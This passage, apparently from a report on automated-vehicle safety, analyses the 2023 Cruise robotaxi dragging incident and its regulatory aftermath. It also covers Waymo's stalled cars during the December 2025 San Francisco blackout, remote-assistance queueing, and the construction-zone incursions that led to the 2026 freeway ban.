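Many of the checks used for fallbacks would have approved the pull-over. Fail-safe trajectories, shielding and gatekeeper all test a planned movement against the objects and hidden areas in the software's model. If the woman is missing from that model, the few metres ahead look clear and the car stops near the kerb, so the plan passes. A proof that the manoeuvre avoids every modelled obstacle would be correct, but the car would still drag her. Running the check on a second computer wouldn't help if both computers used the same tracked objects.

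Placing phantom pedestrians in hidden areas could have caught the error, but only if engineers had extended the method to the space beneath and right beside the car. The software last classified the woman correctly 0.3 seconds before impact, when she was about 2.5 metres from the bumper, so she could not have gone far. A tracker that kept her in the model until sensors showed the space was empty would have ruled out any movement by the car. Koopman similarly recommends accounting for people the software has recently stopped tracking.

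Reachable sets might have made the robotaxi slow down before the impact, because they include the possibility that a pedestrian blocked by traffic turns back. But the Munich software predicts each road user separately and assumes that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, so it too would have missed a person thrown by another car. Certified control only needs to confirm that the lane is clear, without recognising a pedestrian, so it might have triggered the brakes sooner if the lidar could measure the space where she landed. It would not have prevented the dragging unless the certificate also covered the space under the car.

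A check that didn't depend on the lidar finally stopped the robotaxi. The pedestrian's body held back the car, the wheel-speed sensors registered a mismatch, and the software ordered a stop without identifying the cause. According to Quinn Emanuel, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). However, the car needed another 3 seconds to stop, although braking at 5 m/s² from its top speed of 12 km/h takes about 0.7 seconds. Koopman notes that this fits a gradual stop better than the "immediate stop" in Exponent's summary.

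Other evidence was available sooner. The anti-lock brakes reacted when the front wheel ran over the pedestrian, and a side camera showed her lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

The simplest safeguard would have been for the car to wait. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to it within 5 seconds of the impact, and one later recalled being able to "see and hear the bumps". By then the car was moving again, because it had stood still for only a twentieth of a second. A chemical plant's trip normally stays in force until an operator resets it, and a similar rule would have given a person time to look. Koopman thinks a short wait is justified after a collision even though it blocks the road. He suggests public criticism of robotaxis for obstructing traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly, but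 the published investigation doesn't confirm this.

### A rare sequence or a foreseeable one?

Cruise's leaders saw the crash as a freak event that a human had started. Police found the driver of the Nissan, who fled, most at fault, and also cited the pedestrian for a violation. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the crash an "edge case" and kept the fleet running at first. Cruise later wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent estimated that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and concluded that a reasonable human would probably have hit her too.

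Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, replies that it is quite foreseeable for a car to knock a pedestrian into another lane. Designers can make the car slow down when a collision nearby looks likely, without predicting exactly where the person will land. He also points out that the Nissan's driver had no part in the decision to pull over.

Cruise is much easier to defend over the first impact than over the dragging. Exponent itself says that an attentive human driver would have noticed hitting something and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's engineers had also foreseen collisions with pedestrians, since they had written a procedure for responding to them. But they had not adequately allowed for an error in the pedestrian's position, even though the sensors' view is likely to be poor in a collision.

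Rarity is also a weaker defence for a large fleet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Over the 271 million miles that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026, that rate would produce between 3 and 27 such collisions. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles, which at the estimated rates gave a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision, so either Cruise was somewhat unlucky or its estimate was too low.

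The recall covered 950 copies of the driving software. Cruise said its update to the collision-detection subsystem would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The update addresses the dragging, but as described in the filing, it doesn't change how the car approaches an occupied crosswalk or make it anticipate a collision between other road users.

### Suspension, fines and closure

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Cruise's representatives planned to show a video and let it "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection interrupted it in several meetings. In the meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), some of them recalled saying that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". Quinn Emanuel observes that no one would have learned from that phrase that a person was under the car.

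On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Two days later, it paused its driverless fleet everywhere. Vogt resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million.

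The federal penalties were for how Cruise reported the crash. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its first two written crash reports had left out the dragging. It also had to report regularly on its operations, software updates and traffic violations. Two months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, announced a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that employees meant to mislead regulators, but in this agreement Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over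 2023 Crash*.

The robotaxi service never recovered. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Closes Safety Investigation of Cruise Robotaxis* reports that GM decided to close the business, and that a few weeks later NHTSA ended, without further action, its investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. GM absorbed what remained of Cruise into its autonomous driving department, according to Carscoops.

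## Waymo's stopped cars and its withdrawal from freeways, 2025–2026

When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's robotaxis waited at junctions for a person to advise them, unlike the Cruise robotaxi, which drove off before anybody had looked underneath it. Waiting is sensible for one car, but so many waited at once that they worsened the traffic jams.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

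The power cut affected nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns. A car may also ask one of the company's remote assistants to confirm that it can go, and it then waits until somebody answers. Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission this timeline:

- Noon: the first signals fail. For several hours, Waymo's cars cross dark junctions without notable problems.
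- 3 p.m.: Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power.
- 5 p.m.: requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers take longer.
- 5:55 p.m.: Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.
- The next day: service resumes, except where the power is still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the Commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. These stops totaled at least 53 hours. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest, at most 63, ended with someone retrieving it.

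Nobody has published how many cars blocked a road. Waymo says that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. It knew of two cars that first responders had moved. At a hearing earlier in January, the company declined to give the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Its representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

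Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, over three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long wait. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's filing supports his view, since the cars waited for answers as designed.

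### Why the requests piled up

A small model with invented figures shows how quickly such a system can jam. Suppose 300 robotaxis are in the area without power. Each drives for $D = 5$ minutes before it needs a confirmation, and the assistants can give $c = 20$ answers a minute. If a car waits $W$ minutes for each answer, it sends one request every $D + W$ minutes, so $N$ cars send $N/(D+W)$ requests a minute. Once the assistants are fully occupied, this rate can't exceed $c$, which gives

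$$W = \frac{N}{c} - D = \frac{300}{20} - 5 = 10 \text{ minutes.}$$

At any moment, 100 cars are driving and 200 are stopped. On an ordinary evening, each car might need help only once in 30 minutes of driving, so the same 300 cars would send 10 requests a minute. The assistants could answer 20 a minute, so there would hardly be a queue.

Doubling the number of assistants would cut the wait to 2.5 minutes, but 100 cars would still be stopped. Cutting requests to one per 20 minutes of driving or taking 200 cars off the road would clear the queue without extra staff.

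A shortage of assistants may not fully explain the slow answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If the 7,000 crossings all happened between noon and 11 p.m., they averaged about 11 a minute. Seventy assistants who each needed 30 seconds per answer could handle 140 a minute. The evening peak must have been well above the average, and the assistants also had other cities to serve, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that something else slowed the answers.

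One possible explanation is how the company managed its queue of requests. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than its staff can handle. Photographs from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If four are stopped in a line in one lane, answering the three at the back first frees none of them, because the front car still blocks the way. Smith suggests that a company may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its software treats every car as independent.

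### Safe for one car, unsafe for a fleet

The fallbacks in earlier sections protect one vehicle at a time. Suppose each car in a fleet of 300 independently has a 1% chance of being stopped in traffic at any given moment. On average, three are stopped, and the chance that 20 or more are stopped at once is below one in a billion. If a shared cause instead stops the whole fleet 1% of the time, the average is still three, but all 300 cars stop at once. Statistics for individual cars would be the same in both cases. Pressure sensors miscalibrated by a technician present the same problem, because they all fail together.

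Where the cars stop also matters. If an ambulance needs one lane of a two-lane street, one robotaxi can stop without blocking it, but two stopped side by side would block it. The fleet's safe set is therefore smaller than the individual cars' safe sets suggest, and no check on a single car can detect this.

The power cut also affected several things the cars' fallback depended on. It put out the traffic lights, which created the need for help, and shut off electricity at Waymo's facilities. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it also knocked out cellular networks, although Waymo blames the backlog, not lost connections. Axios warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stopped in the street. Fukushima's designers had also provided backups that one natural disaster could disable together.

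### Remote assistance as part of the fallback

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions or suggest a path, but they don't drive the cars, and the car's software can reject their advice. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked several companies what happens when this kind of help fails. Their letters describe quite different designs. For example, Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless truck that gets no answer should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

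| Company | If help is late or the connection fails | Can staff move the vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The truck carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself | No |
| Zoox | The robotaxi can pull over without help, and the company can reduce the number in service when its staff are busy | No |
| Waymo | If the connection fails, the car looks for a place to pull over | Only from a fast road onto the shoulder, at 2 mph, and never used outside training |
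| Tesla | Withheld as confidential | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

In the December stops, Waymo's cars waited at junctions for slow answers to their requests. They were designed to look for somewhere to pull over if they lost their connection, but not if an answer was slow. A time limit on the wait would be an obvious remedy, but a car at the front of a junction may have nowhere to pull over when the time runs out. It would be better for the car to have a stopping place within reach before it sends a request, like the drone's landing site in Sinha and colleagues' work.

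Smith takes a stricter view and says that if a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, its system arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4.

Even a car that has stopped in a good place may need people to get it moving again. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes what can happen after a minimal risk manoeuvre. On a hard shoulder, remote staff may have time to think, because the risk of staying there is only slightly above the accepted level. Elsewhere, they may have to choose between leaving the car and moving it when both are too dangerous. The paper concludes that remote and on-site staff seem indispensable while automated vehicles are being introduced. A company that uses stopping as its fallback therefore also needs enough staff to get its cars moving again.

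Missy Cummings of George Mason University told reporters that the power cut showed a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). After receiving the companies' answers, Markey (2026) asked the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, to investigate, and called the industry "deeply opaque" about its reliance on human operators. Waymo had told him how many assistants it has but not how often its cars request help, which is needed to estimate the risk of another backlog.

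### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two main changes after the power cut. It added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, and cars with this information request fewer confirmations.

In the queue model, the alert helps the company withdraw cars earlier, and the blackout marking lengthens the driving time between requests. Both should work better than hiring more assistants. But each skipped confirmation also removes a check by a person. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution in its early deployment, and the cars' 7,000 crossings suggest that many of them are unnecessary. Junctions are harder to handle when a police officer directs traffic in place of the dead signal, as happened in San Francisco that weekend. Treating the junction as a four-way stop is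 then wrong, and a car that proceeds more confidently may disobey the officer.

### Blocked ambulances and the federal warning

A single stopped car can also do harm if it stops in the wrong place. In March 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to the scene. Three people died in the shooting and 14 went to hospital. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) uses the case to argue that a car can avoid every collision and still endanger people. The paper doesn't establish whether the delay affected any of the victims.

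On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven straight into emergency scenes, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison denied that such scenes are rare "edge cases", the term Cruise's chief executive had used for the 2023 crash. He called for meetings by the end of the month, where developers would present their solutions.

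The letter names no company and gives no numbers. It was also unclear how NHTSA would penalise a company for conduct that could get a human driver fined or jailed, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). California had planned more specific rules for the same month. Companies would have to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and officials could order driverless cars to stay out of an area, AI Directory reports. The 30-second limit would address the slow answers of December.

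Morrison's list combines two opposite failures. Some cars block ambulances by stopping where they should have kept moving or made room, while others drive into emergency scenes when they should have stopped or turned away earlier. Making cars stop more readily would reduce the second failure but could easily increase the first.

### Cars that should have stopped

Most of Waymo's recalls from this period concern cars that failed to stop or stay stopped. In December 2025, the company recalled software that let cars set off again while a school bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) covers cars that might slow for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure.

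The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

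According to the report, the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. Waymo's update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The company also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

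The safety filter described earlier might not have prevented these events. A closed lane may be empty for hundreds of metres, so a car could enter it and still have room to brake for anything in the way. Stopping from 29 m/s (65 mph) takes about 99 metres, assuming the same half-second delay and 5 m/s² braking as before. The danger is that workers believe the lane is closed and act as if no traffic will enter it. The filter would reject the manoeuvre only if the closure itself were a constraint and the car had detected it.

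If that constraint were absolute, a car could not enter an empty closed lane even when that was the only way to avoid a crash. Engineers therefore have to decide which hazards justify entering a closed lane. The recall report, filed in July, suggests that Waymo's software had sometimes handled this trade-off badly.

### The freeway ban and pause

The June update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports, citing a later recall notice, that at least eight similar events occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the risk, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

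The California DMV also cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates that event to 5 November, before the update. These may be separate events, or one of the dates may be wrong. The date matters because only entries after 6 November would show that the update had failed.

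On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the events on Route 101 had involved no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway driving everywhere else too. Its freeway service had covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California ban remains until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

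The DMV's other reason was an encounter with the California Highway Patrol on Interstate 280. Officers were carrying out a *traffic break*, or rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic behind it so that debris or a crash further ahead can be cleared. The Waymo car tried to pass, but the officers managed to hold it back, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

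Nothing triggered a fallback, so the fallback itself did not fail. The car kept driving as if the road ahead were open to it. An emergency stop would have been a poor response, since the traffic behind was still moving. The car should have slowed down and followed the patrol car, which would have required understanding what the officer wanted.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. At these junctions, cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still developing the remedy for closed lanes, but had reportedly already installed the update for hand signals (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

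### Cars that take instructions from people

Tandon and colleagues propose that cars should interact with the people on the scene instead of relying on stopping. They divide this into three abilities:

1. *Perception.* The car recognises police officers, firefighters and road workers, and interprets their gestures. It also reads digital notices of road closures where authorities publish them.
2. *Planning.* The car turns a spoken instruction, such as "pull over at the curb", into a path. Before following it, the car checks whether the instruction is feasible, lawful and safe.
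3. *Control.* Remote staff guide the car, or in some designs drive it, so that first responders don't have to move it themselves.

Some of the parts exist. One gesture-recognition system they review interpreted traffic controllers correctly almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. It was tested under controlled conditions, with a limited set of standard gestures and none of the smoke or bad weather of a real emergency. Even at that accuracy, if officers had directed a tenth of the 7,000 crossings in San Francisco, the system would have misread the officer at about 21 of them. A car that mistakes "go" for "stop" blocks the road, while the opposite error could send it into crossing traffic.

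Tandon and colleagues therefore want the software to estimate how confident it is in both the meaning of a gesture and the authority of the person making it. Hogan likewise asks what happens if somebody who isn't a police officer waves a car through a red light. Such a car would still need a safety filter. The instruction could change what the car tries to do, while the filter checked that the car still had a way to avoid a collision. Waymo's software already treats advice from remote assistants in a similar way.

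The paper reviews published incidents and research but does not test a combined system. Its table of stopping incidents also includes cars that drove through emergency scenes, one that drove away from police, and the Cruise crash, in which the car stopped, then set off again and dragged the pedestrian. Those cases support the call for better understanding of people and scenes, but they are not evidence against stopping. The case for cars that understand officers is strongest at junctions where traffic is directed by hand, because a car there should neither stop indefinitely nor follow the usual rules. The paper cites an independent review that found some commercial robotaxis could already respond to police gestures, but Waymo's November recall shows that this ability can be far from reliable.

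### The incidents and the crash record

In its letter to Markey, Waymo reported that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's more recent figures, cited above, show a larger reduction.

Avoiding nine in ten serious crashes outweighs one evening's traffic jams. The closed-lane events were also rare. If Waymo's cars drove four million miles a week, as they did in February, they covered about 24 million miles in the six weeks from 1 October. Eleven events in that distance is roughly one per 2 million miles, though the rate per freeway mile must have been much higher. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

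But the crash comparison can't show whether the DMV was right to act. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance causes no crash, so any harm to the patient doesn't appear in the figures. And because the human benchmark excludes freeways, even a very good record on city streets is weak evidence about cars that enter construction zones at freeway speed. Waymo would need a separate comparison for freeways, and it can't collect more driverless miles for that comparison until its cars return to them.
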